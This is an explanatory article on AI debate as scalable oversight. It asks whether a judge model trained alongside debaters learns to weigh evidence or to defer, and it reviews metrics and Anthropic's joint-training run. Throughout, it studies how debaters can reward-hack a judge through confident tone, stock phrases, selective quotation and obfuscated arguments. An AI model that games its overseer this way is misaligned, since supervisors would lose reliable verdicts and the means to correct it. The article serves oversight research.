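# Debate judges trained alongside debaters: do they weigh evidence or learn to defer?

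## Debate, its judge, and four ways to train the judge

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the debaters learn from the result. The judge can be a person or another model, and it normally knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. Researchers study debate as a way to achieve *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that their supervisors could not do or check alone.

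When the judge is a language model, developers have to decide whether to train it, what examples to use, and whether to keep training it while the debaters learn to persuade it. The debaters usually learn only from the judge's verdict, so any flaw in the judge also affects their training.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the original version in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, and may be instructed to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. After training, users can take the model's opening answer without holding a debate, because the model has been trained to open with answers it can defend.

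"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, and the debate is useful only if it ends when neither side could change that opinion again.

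Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues state this claim explicitly and leave it to be tested by experiment. If the claim is true, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own).

Complexity theory supplies their formal argument that a weak judge can be enough. Let $H$ be a judge that can run only polynomial-time computations, roughly those whose running time stays manageable as the question grows. Alone, the judge can settle $H(q)$ for a question $q$. With one adviser who supplies evidence $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, whose answers it can check but might never find. With two opposed advisers the form becomes

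$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

which means that some claim $x$ survives every possible reply $y$. If the number of turns may grow polynomially too, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Suppose, for example, the question is how many primes there are below an enormous number. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

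Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the judge in this proof is limited but never wrong. The judge also stays the same throughout. Real judges make mistakes, and a refutation helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether people could judge debates accurately when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception.

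### How experimenters play it

The zero-sum contest is still the standard way to learn from debate, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In the 2018 game, the debaters chose their own answers and could agree, but in most experiments now the experimenter assigns the sides, so that one debater always defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one. They are usually called the honest and the dishonest debater, names that describe the assignment and imply nothing about intent. The prompts in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) make winning each debater's primary objective and forbid it to concede. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested another variant in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which a proposer offers a solution and a critic responds to it.

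The two debaters are commonly copies of one model, which is called self-play. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of equal strength because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They also expected self-play to provide a curriculum, because a beginner only has to beat another beginner and the task gets harder as its opponent improves. They borrowed the idea from programs that mastered Go and chess through self-play. But in Go the rules determine the winner, so a player cannot win by misleading a judge.

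Experimenters also need debaters who are better than the judge at something, as Irving stressed in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. The common solution is to hide a story from the judge. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers read each passage in full. Five other people then had 45 seconds with the text to answer each question. Questions that most of them got wrong went into a HARD subset. Readers without a time limit confirmed that every question had one right answer and marked the best wrong answer as a distractor.

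For debate, experimenters keep the correct answer and the best distractor and drop the other options. The debaters read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly, and the prompt tells the judge to trust no others. This stops a debater from passing off an invented quotation as verified, but not from quoting selectively or misreading a line.

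The task has weak points. A long enough debate would quote the whole story, so the judge could ignore the arguments and read the story instead. Many of the stories are also freely available on the web, so a model judge may have seen them during its original training. Experimenters therefore often add a blind judge as a control, which sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. If a judge does no better than the blind one, the debate isn't helping it.

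A second control tests what the opponent contributes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which the judge hears a single expert who argues for the correct answer half of the time and for the wrong one otherwise. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, that technique teaches the model to sound truthful. If a judge in consultancy always believes the expert, its verdicts will be right exactly 50% of the time.

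To measure how good a debater is at winning, experimenters borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each debater $i$ gets a number $E_i$, fitted to the results of many head-to-head debates, such that debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Debaters with equal ratings have even odds of winning, and a debater rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had each pair argue both sides and averaged the results.

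Elo ratings can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, which makes them useful where nobody knows those answers, but a debater can also raise its rating by fooling the judge. Researchers therefore compare Elo with judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, to see whether accuracy rises or falls as debaters get stronger. Ratings also depend on the judge that produced them, so they are harder to compare when the judge is changing too.

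### Who learns, from what, and when

Irving and colleagues expected models to stand in for human judges because human time is expensive. They thought such a model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Experiments since then have trained the judge in four ways.

| Arrangement | When the judge trains | What the judge learns from | What the debaters do |
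|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | Never | Nothing beyond its prompt | Stay fixed, or adapt to the judge |
| Judge trained on unchanging debaters | Once, on finished debates | Usually correct answers | Stay fixed |
| Judge trained, then fixed | Before the debaters train | Human verdicts or correct answers | Train against the frozen judge |
| Co-trained judge | During the debaters' training | Usually correct answers | Train in the same run |

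An untrained judge is an off-the-shelf model given instructions. Khan and colleagues used several such judges and didn't train the debaters either. They made the debaters more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing (best-of-N sampling). Other experimenters do train debaters against an untrained judge, so only the debaters adapt.

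In the second arrangement, only the judge is trained. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* describes fine-tuning the weaker GPT-3.5 (training it further on a narrow task) on debates written by the stronger GPT-4o. GPT-4o was not trained, so its debates did not adapt to what the judge had learned. The post lists joint training of the two models as future work.

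In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the judge first and then the debater. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies so that it would give sensible probabilities and not agree too readily with a lone consultant. They then kept this judge fixed while they trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side.

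This order dates from the original 2018 proposal. In its one machine experiment, Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, an image classifier, to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. They then froze the judge and let two players argue over a digit by revealing pixels of their own choice.

They did not train everything together because joint training "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", and debate is meant for cases where nobody has that knowledge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described how a joint agenda at Anthropic and New York University proposed to address this, by training the judge extensively on questions that people can check and then using it on harder ones that they cannot. He called that transfer a big open question.

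In the setup Bowman described, training alternates between the judge and the debaters. The judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude 2, learns to predict the correct answer from the arguments. The debaters, also built on Claude 2, learn from the judge's confidence rather than directly from the correct answer: if the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. Because very few experiments of this kind use language models, much of what anyone can say about co-trained judges has to come from the other arrangements.

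Training the judge on correct answers rewards any route to the right verdict, including remembering the story and ignoring the debate. Michael and colleagues feared this outcome because such a judge would give the debaters nothing useful to learn from. They suggested that training on human verdicts might help, but they weren't sure it would be enough. A judge trained this way also learns human errors, and one that imitates people perfectly will be misled by the same arguments that mislead them.

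### What could go wrong, and what could go right

A judge trained alongside a stronger model may learn to agree with it. If the stronger model is usually right, agreeing leads to correct verdicts and takes much less work than checking its evidence. Debate makes this harder because two copies of the stronger model contradict each other and the judge has to pick one. The judge might base its choice on a verified quotation that settles the matter. It might also rely on a confident tone or on who spoke last, if the honest debater happens to sound more confident or speak last more often at some stage of training.

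A judge like that can look accurate for a while. But the debaters are rewarded according to the verdict, and a dishonest debater can easily sound confident. Once verdicts depend on tone, a false answer stated confidently wins as often as a true one, and the judge no longer constrains what the debaters say.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker addressed the general worry that rewarding debaters for winning teaches them to manipulate. His answer relied on the opponent to point out the manipulation and on the judge to credit only debaters who argue in good faith. This is reasonable, but it requires a judge that still responds to such objections.

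The opposite hope is that continued training will make the judge harder to fool. Every judge has weaknesses, and a frozen judge keeps them. Training rewards debaters for whatever wins, so an argument that exploits a weakness once will turn up more and more often. A judge that is still learning sees that argument alongside the correct answer and can learn to discount it. For this reason, Michael and colleagues recommended continual human supervision of an AI judge. As the debaters improve, this should limit reward hacking, in which they earn reward through the judge's errors instead of through better answers. Bowman worried that human judges, at least, might have blind spots that no amount of correction removes.

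A judge trained alongside debaters could plausibly learn to weigh evidence or to defer, and only training them together can show which happens. A frozen judge may already tend to defer, but it can't develop or lose that habit during the run. A judge trained on unchanging debaters can pick up a bad habit, but its accuracy may never suffer because the debaters aren't learning to exploit it.

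## How to tell deference from judgment

Judge accuracy alone cannot show whether a judge weighs arguments or defers to whoever makes them. This is easiest to see in consultancy, where the judge hears only one speaker.

### One speaker who is right half the time

Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). The judge agrees with the speaker whenever it accepts. It is correct when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the speaker is right half of the time, then

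$$\text{agreement} = \frac{t+f}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{t+1-f}{2}.$$

Suppose training lowers the share of right answers a judge accepts, $t$, from 0.90 to 0.75, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, $f$, from 0.50 to 0.35. Its accuracy stays at 70%, but its agreement with the speaker falls from 70% to 55%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would miss the change.

If experimenters report both agreement and accuracy, readers can calculate $f$, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, as agreement minus accuracy plus one half. Agreement alone gives a minimum for $f$. Arnesen and colleagues found that an untrained judge agreed with their consultant 72% of the time, so it accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one.

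*Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge that applies the criteria properly with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, calling the answer correct with probability $P_+$. Under this model, $P_c = t - f$, the rate at which the judge calls correct answers correct minus the rate at which it calls incorrect answers correct. For the judge in the example, $P_c$ is 0.40 both before and after training. When it guesses, however, it now says "correct" 58% of the time, down from 83% before training. This is only one description of the figures, since a judge that weighed every answer a little could also produce them.

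The quantity $t - f$ is also known as Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by it, or by the equivalent $(J+1)/2$. If a share $x$ of a model's answers is right, the judge accepts a share

$$y = t\,x + f\,(1-x),$$

so when the model's true accuracy rises by 10 points, acceptance rises by only $10J$ points, or 4 in the example. Acceptance also rises if the answers stay the same and the judge becomes more lenient. When both are training, a model that wins more often may be giving better answers or facing a softer judge, and the win rate cannot separate the two. At the extreme, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, a judge that calls everything correct gives every model a perfect score.

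### When the speaker is usually right

Experimenters who assign the sides can keep the speaker right exactly half the time. They lose that control when a model proposes its own answers, which normally improve with training.

If the model is right 90% of the time, a judge that always accepts its answers scores 90% but detects no errors. The judge from the example would score 86% with its original habits and only 74% with its later, more sceptical ones. Training on correct answers would therefore push it back towards its original habits, and then towards accepting every answer.

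This shortcut is rational. The odds start at nine to one in favour of the answer, so the judge should reject it only if the evidence it sees is more than nine times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A weak judge may rarely find evidence that strong.

Untrained judges already lean heavily towards acceptance. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 language models to check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback.

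A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which works out to an accuracy of about 82%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore put it below judges that accepted most of the invalid feedback.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is a common remedy. It measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right). Let $x$ again be the share of answers that are right, and $y$ the share that the judge accepts. Then

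$$\text{MCC} = \frac{(t-f)\,\sqrt{x(1-x)}}{\sqrt{y(1-y)}}.$$

If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 85 of the right answers and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones has an accuracy of 90% and a Matthews correlation of 0.44. A judge that accepts everything is also 90% accurate, but its $t-f$ and $1-y$ are both zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zero counts of rejected answers with a tiny number, let that number approach zero, and get a correlation of 0. A judge that accepted 99% of answers at random would also have an expected correlation of about 0, without that convention.

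*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tracks this coefficient during training and treats a fall in it as a sign that the debaters are exploiting the judge. The false acceptance rate is still needed, because the coefficient can be higher for a judge that believes more wrong answers. In the consultancy example, it is 0.44 for the credulous judge and 0.40 for the sceptical one.

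### Two speakers who disagree

In a debate over two answers, the judge cannot agree with both debaters, because accepting one answer means rejecting the other. Every error is therefore a verdict for the dishonest debater, and the false acceptance rate is one minus the accuracy. Similarly, Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable for head-to-head comparisons because the right and wrong labels balance automatically.

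Experimenters can shuffle the speaking order so that it carries no information about the truth. Deference then has to take another form, such as relying on tone or on whichever debater is stronger overall, because experimenters cannot shuffle tone or skill in the same way.

### How a judge could learn to trust confidence, and unlearn it

A toy model, with invented numbers, shows what continued training could change. Suppose the judge notices two things in each debate: which side has the better evidence and which side sounds more confident. Let $E = 1$ if the honest debater has the better evidence and $E = -1$ if the dishonest one does, and define $C$ in the same way for confidence. The judge gives the correct answer the probability

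$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w_E E - w_C C)},$$

where the weights $w_E$ and $w_C$ are what it learns.

Early in training, the honest debater has the better evidence in 70% of debates and sounds more confident in 80%. If the two cues are otherwise independent, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ for evidence and $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for confidence. Because confidence has the larger weight, the judge always sides with the more confident debater, even when the evidence favors the other. It is right in 80% of debates, compared with 70% if it followed the evidence alone.

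Then both debaters learn to sound confident, and which one sounds more confident becomes random. A frozen judge still follows tone, so its accuracy drops to 50%. A judge that is still learning adjusts $w_C$ after each debate in proportion to $(1-p)\,C$. It lowers the weight a lot when tone misleads it, because $p is low, and raises it by less when tone happens to be right, because $p$ is higher. The weight shrinks towards zero, and the judge ends up following the evidence.

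| How often the honest debater sounds more confident | Accuracy of the frozen judge | Accuracy of the judge after further learning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of debates | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% |

The result assumes that the judge keeps receiving correct answers, learns faster than the debaters find new tricks, and can tell evidence from tone. It also assumes that the evidence stays informative. If the dishonest debater learned to quote misleadingly, the 70% would fall as well. The frozen judge does worse only because the debaters still differ somewhat in tone. If they sounded exactly alike, $C$ would be zero and even the frozen judge would rely on the evidence.

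The model also assumes that a liar can sound confident as easily as an honest speaker can. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains that a signal can remain fully informative if faking it is harder for those who have less to show. This could plausibly apply to verified quotations in a debate, because a wrong answer usually has fewer good ones to support it, but it hardly applies to tone.

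Frankel and Kartik's model gives a reason to doubt that continued learning is enough. A decision-maker, such as a search engine ranking websites, scores people on data they can inflate, and some are better at inflating it than others. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating how much weight the data deserves, it may settle on a weight that fits the data perfectly and still gives poor decisions. In their example, it starts with a weight of 1 and settles at 0.7. It would do better to commit to 0.6, because a lower weight gives people less reason to inflate the data, which makes the data more informative.

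A co-trained judge resembles the decision-maker in Frankel and Kartik's model that keeps re-estimating, so it might do better to give confidence even less weight than its training data justify. The analogy is loose because the loss in their model arises when some people can inflate their signals more than others. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it. Debaters that are copies of one language model should be about equally good at sounding confident, although one may have the easier side to defend.

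There is some evidence that a judge can learn to drop a bad cue. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), debaters picked up stock phrases that the judge favored. According to a reply below the post, this stopped being a problem once the judge was trained in parallel with the debaters. The reply gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the judge had relied on those phrases or what it relied on afterwards.

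### Five tests

Researchers can't read $w_E$ and $w_C$ directly from a real language model, so they have to infer what a judge relies on by varying other factors and observing how its verdicts change.

Comparing the main judge with the blind judge shows whether the arguments contribute anything. When the main judge is trained, the blind judge needs the same training, because the main judge might improve by memorising answers or learning what correct answers tend to look like. Radhakrishnan therefore trained a blind judge on the same questions and correct answers and tested both judges on 500 questions held out from training. A main judge that outperforms the blind judge must be using something in the debate, but it could still be using tone rather than evidence. The judge in the toy model would beat a guessing blind judge by 30 points while ignoring the evidence whenever the two conflict.

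To check whether a judge defers to the stronger debater, researchers can plot its accuracy against the Elo gap between the honest and the dishonest debater. A judge that went by debating skill alone would pick an honest debater with a 200-point advantage about 76% of the time, and one with a 200-point disadvantage about 24% of the time. A judge that responded only to the truth would have the same high accuracy at every gap. At a gap of zero, neither side is the better debater, so any accuracy above 50% shows how much the truth helps. Radhakrishnan compared judges by the area under the plotted line.

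However, a steep line does not prove deference, because a stronger debater may win by finding better evidence, and a judge that weighs evidence carefully should respond to it.

Researchers can also show the debates to a judge that the debaters never trained against. If the debaters have learned one judge's quirks, their advantage should shrink. Arnesen and colleagues did this with an untrained GPT-4o. Across copies of the model saved at different points in training, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This is good evidence that the debaters had not just learned one judge's quirks, but it can't rule out a weakness that both judges share. For example, two language models may well both favor a confident tone.

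When the judge and the debaters train together, a single accuracy curve combines their effects. Testing every judge checkpoint with every debater checkpoint separates them. If later judges score higher on the same debates, the judge has improved. If a given judge's accuracy falls with later debaters, the debaters have become more misleading to it. A judge that does well only with debaters from its own stage of training has adapted to their habits and may have forgotten how to handle earlier debaters.

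Kenton and colleagues built a smaller grid of this kind for two debaters. They paired each checkpoint with opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, because the win rate in self-play can stay steady while both players are still changing. Their judge was frozen, so the grid had no judge dimension. Adding one would not fully replace a separate run with a frozen judge, because late debaters have trained against late judges and may never have learned to exploit the weaknesses of an early one.

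The most direct test is to change the style of a speech without changing its claims or quotations. For example, an experimenter can rewrite the dishonest debater's speech in a more confident tone and count how many verdicts flip. Some will flip by chance, so the experimenter also needs to know how often the judge changes its verdict when the speech stays the same. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reports both kinds of figure for language-model judges, as a robustness rate and a consistency rate. Its judges showed more bias on a dataset where the competing answers were close in quality than on one about facts, so a test that uses only lopsided debates could miss the bias.

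The reverse change, removing a decisive quotation while keeping the tone, is just as important. A judge that ignored both tone and evidence and relied on its memory of the story would easily pass the first version of the test but fail this one.

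## The judge and the debaters trained together

Only one published experiment appears to have trained a language-model judge in the same run as its debaters. Ansh Radhakrishnan led it at Anthropic and described it in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, an informal report. Over 50 training steps, the judge became more accurate and sided with wrong answers less often. The improvement is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show what the judge learned to rely on.

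### What the agenda asked for

Bowman and his Anthropic colleague Tamera Lanham had written the agenda that Anthropic shared with New York University. It set almost no rules for the debate. The debaters would learn what convinces the judge, the judge would learn which habits of debate lead to accurate verdicts, and norms would emerge as both learned. Bowman and Lanham hoped that a less capable judge could then learn anything that a more capable debater could fully justify to it.

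The agenda called for training the judge with a "fixed population of debaters", but also for training the debaters simultaneously with the judge. The two are hard to reconcile unless "fixed" refers to the list of models and not to their weights. In the experiment, the debaters and the judge trained simultaneously.

The agenda also allowed a debate to end undecided if neither side made a complete case. This guarded against obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case whose flaw is too hard to find. Radhakrishnan left this option out for simplicity, so the judge always had to choose an answer.

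### The setup

The debaters could read the QuALITY story, but the judge could not. Radhakrishnan used 2,086 questions with two answers each, holding out a random 500 for testing and training on the other 1,586.

The judge and the debaters were all built on Claude 2, so the judge was about as capable as the debaters and lacked only access to the story. Debate is meant for a harder case, in which the judge also reasons less well than the models it supervises.

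Each debater wrote one long argument without seeing its opponent's. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. A debater could still anticipate obvious objections, but it couldn't respond to a false claim its opponent made. That leaves the judge comparing two separate essays and removes much of the reason for having an opponent.

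Software verified the quotations, and debaters could quote as much as they liked. The amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, so seeing more of the story does not explain why the judge improved.

Before any reinforcement learning, the team checked that stronger selection produced stronger debaters. They used best-of-N sampling, with the judge choosing the most convincing argument while the other side only asserted its answer. Elo ratings rose steadily with the number of samples. The same judge selected the arguments and picked the winners, so the ratings were almost certain to rise, and Radhakrishnan agreed with a commenter that this was basically a sanity check.

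### One question in training

Training on a single question goes as follows.

1. The program draws a question at random. With a preset probability, it also marks the question as one for the judge to learn from.
2. One debater model writes an argument for answer A and, from a separate prompt, an argument for answer B.
3. The judge reads the question, both answers and both arguments. It produces a logit for each answer, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Call these scores $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$.
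4. Reinforcement learning updates the debater on both arguments. The rewards are
$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A.$$
5. If the program marked the question, the judge trains to name the correct answer after reading this debate. A blind judge gets the same training without the arguments.

The two debaters' rewards always add up to zero. If the judge gives answer A probability $p$ and answer B the rest, the debater arguing for A receives the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This reward is 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, and about 4.6 at 99%, with no upper limit. A debater therefore gains more by making a fairly confident judge almost certain than by making an undecided judge fairly confident. This gives debaters a strong incentive to look for arguments that make the judge overconfident.

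The correct answer affects the debaters only through the judge, whose supervised training works much like the learning rule in the toy model of confidence and evidence. It is unclear whether the judge learned faster than the debaters found new tricks, as assumed in that model, because Radhakrishnan does not report how often the judge trained.

The debaters initially also received a reward from a preference model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer). This reward was unnecessary, since further experiments with only the judge's rewards gave qualitatively similar results.

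### What changed over 50 steps

Radhakrishnan tested the judge on the 500 held-out questions at the start of training, after 25 steps and after 50 steps. Each version judged debates between debaters from a pool that included different stages of training. Each debater always argued against an equally strong copy of itself.

| Training step | Judge accuracy | Verdicts for the wrong answer | Blind judge accuracy | Judge's lead over the blind judge |
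|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

By the end of training, the judge sided with the dishonest debater 4.6 percentage points less often, a fall of about a sixth. The judge's lead over the blind judge nearly doubled. The blind judge memorised answers to the training questions, but this didn't help it with new questions, so the main judge must have learned something from the debates.

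However, the blind judge was right about two-thirds of the time even before training. Some wrong answers may look implausible even without the story, or Claude 2 may have seen the stories before. The debate therefore corrected only about 18% of the errors a judge would make without it at the start of training, and about 32% at the end.

The debaters also became better at winning. Their Elo ratings rose with training, and selecting the best of several arguments raised them further. Bowman put the gain at about 100 points. Radhakrishnan plotted the ratings separately for the honest and dishonest roles. According to Bowman, the dishonest debater became more effective and the transcripts contained more manipulation, but the system as a whole produced more correct answers.

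That result applies when both debaters are equally strong. When one was stronger, the difference still seriously affected the judge's accuracy. The judge from step 50 did notably better than earlier versions on Radhakrishnan's measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against the Elo gap, but it had clear room for improvement.

A larger area doesn't prove that the judge became less sensitive to debating skill, because the area also grows if the judge becomes more accurate at every skill gap. When the debaters are equally skilled, 73.1% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 174 Elo points for the honest side, and 77.7% to about 217. If skill had exactly the same effect on both judges, their accuracy would be as follows.

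| Honest debater's Elo lead | Judge at step 0 | Judge at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 60% | 66% |
| 0 | 73% | 78% |
| +100 | 83% | 86% |

These figures for unequal debaters are calculated rather than measured. The later judge has the larger area and its accuracy varies slightly less, although debating skill adds the same number of Elo points in both columns. The measured improvement could therefore be the same gain in accuracy counted twice.

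### Better judge, same value from stronger debaters

Radhakrishnan also plotted each judge's accuracy against the strength of the debaters, again with equally strong opponents. If debate works as hoped, judges should be more accurate with stronger debaters, who find better evidence and expose more errors. The plot showed no strong trend. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited capabilities probably explained this, and did not see it as a clear setback for debate.

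This doesn't contradict the finding that the judge improved. The accuracy table compares judges, averaging over the debaters, and shows that later judges are more accurate. The plot compares debaters while keeping the judge the same, and accuracy stays about level. For instance, an early judge could be right 73% of the time with both weak and strong debaters, while a later judge is right 78% of the time with both.

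Bowman credited the whole multi-agent game with making the judge better at eliciting true information. But the flat line suggests that most of the gain came from showing the judge correct answers, and that better arguments contributed little on their own. This is a problem because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, where the debaters can keep training but the judge cannot. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues could still claim to be the first to show that training models to win debates can produce more accurate verdicts.

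The flat accuracy line is also mildly reassuring. If the debaters had mainly learned to deceive, accuracy should have fallen as they got stronger. But the average could stay flat if better evidence raised accuracy in some debates while better tricks lowered it in others.

### What the judge might have learned

The gain could be due to chance, but that's not very likely. Radhakrishnan tested the first and last judges on the same 500 questions, so neither could have drawn an easier set. With separate sets, each judge's accuracy of around 75% would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the 95% interval for the 4.6-point gain would run from about −0.7 to 9.9. With the same questions and one verdict on each, the gain would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the judges disagreed on fewer than about 28% of them. Disagreement that low seems likely between two versions of one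 model only 50 steps apart, and averaging over several debaters should reduce the noise further.

This calculation covers only the choice of questions, not differences between training runs, and the post gives a single series of results without intervals. Accuracy was still rising at step 50, so we can't tell from the figures whether accuracy would have levelled off or the debaters would later have found a way around the judge.

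The judge cannot have gained simply by siding with the stronger debater, because the debaters in these tests were equally strong. But it could have learned to spot signs of lying. A debater that has read the story may hedge more when it has to defend the wrong answer, or string together quotations that don't quite fit. A judge trained on correct answers would quickly pick up such signs. Training then rewards the debater for removing them, but 50 steps may not have been enough.

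This explanation fits the debaters' stock phrases, which stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too. Radhakrishnan describes a debater that always opened its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the other answer looked right at first glance. If the debater used this phrase mainly when arguing for the wrong answer, a judge trained on the correct answers could learn to distrust it. The debater would then be rewarded for dropping the phrase, even if the judge never weighed the evidence.

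There is some evidence that the arguments themselves improved. Radhakrishnan read roughly 30 debates without knowing which version of the debater had written them, and found that training generally made the debater better at finding the best case and evidence for its side. This is a useful check on the ratings, but it is one person's impression and doesn't cover the judge.

Verified quotations don't guarantee a correct answer either, as one published debate shows. The question was whether a character called Dan flew another, Blote, to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer is the prison. The debater for the factory gave several verified quotations, including a directory listing for a company called "Time, Incorporated". The debater for the prison relied on a quotation that the software had marked as unverified, in which Dan remarks "This is where they do time" and their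 flying vehicle passes through a barred door.

A judge that followed its instructions and trusted only verified quotations would lean towards the factory and get this question wrong. Giving the unverified passage some credit would help here but would make the judge easier to fool with invented quotations. Accuracy alone doesn't show which habit training encouraged. An experimenter could find out by swapping the verification marks while leaving the arguments unchanged.

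Radhakrishnan held out questions at random, and QuALITY has several questions about each story. Unless the split also kept the stories apart, the judge may have been tested on stories it had already read quotations from during training. The blind judge doesn't control for this, because it never saw any quotations.

The second concerns best-of-N selection, because the judge that chose the most convincing argument apparently also gave the verdict. If so, each version of the judge read debates selected to persuade it. The texts therefore differed even though the debater models were the same, and part of the gain could come from the later judge selecting better arguments.

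The joint run shows that a judge can improve while its debaters learn to persuade it, but not that training them together works better than training the judge first. A comparison with a frozen judge would have helped most. The team trained debaters against a frozen judge before the joint run, but the post gives no accuracy figures for that stage. It also doesn't compare the jointly trained judge with one trained on a fixed collection of debates.

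### The proposed test: freeze the judge and change the task

Radhakrishnan proposed a more convincing experiment, a form of sandwiching. In sandwiching, a model has an advantage over its overseer, and experimenters who know the answers check how well the overseer does.

In the first stage, the debaters and the judge train together on several tasks with known answers. Both should improve on new questions from those tasks. In the second stage, the experimenters freeze the judge and choose a task that neither it nor the debaters have seen. A debater trains by self-play on this task, with the frozen judge's verdicts as its reward. Radhakrishnan suggested that this debater should probably not share weights with the first-stage debaters. The experimenters use the correct answers only to measure whether the judge becomes reliably accurate as the arguments get stronger.

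This setup reproduces the situation for which Irving and colleagues designed debate, where nobody can correct the judge during the game. It also separates the two explanations for the judge's improvement much better than the original experiment. If the judge had learned one debater's habits on one kind of story, those lessons should help little with a different debater on another task. If it relied on tone or verification marks, the new debater would have time to exploit that, and the judge could not respond. A judge that weighs evidence, by contrast, should do better as the arguments improve.

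The test would need a baseline in which the original judge, with no joint training, faces a debater trained against it on the same new task. Otherwise a good result might only mean that the task was easy for Claude. The experimenters would also need to track accuracy long enough to see whether it falls after rising.

Radhakrishnan needed more tasks to run the test, and considered the shortage of tasks and data the biggest bottleneck. The team was looking for some tasks where the debater knows more than the judge and others where it is more capable. The original experiment did not cover the second kind, which is closer to how debate would eventually be used.

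### Other attempts at joint training

No later run is known to have trained a language-model judge and its debaters together, though one may exist in recent or unpublished work. Michael and colleagues had planned to train an AI judge first and the debaters afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues followed that order, and Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen throughout.

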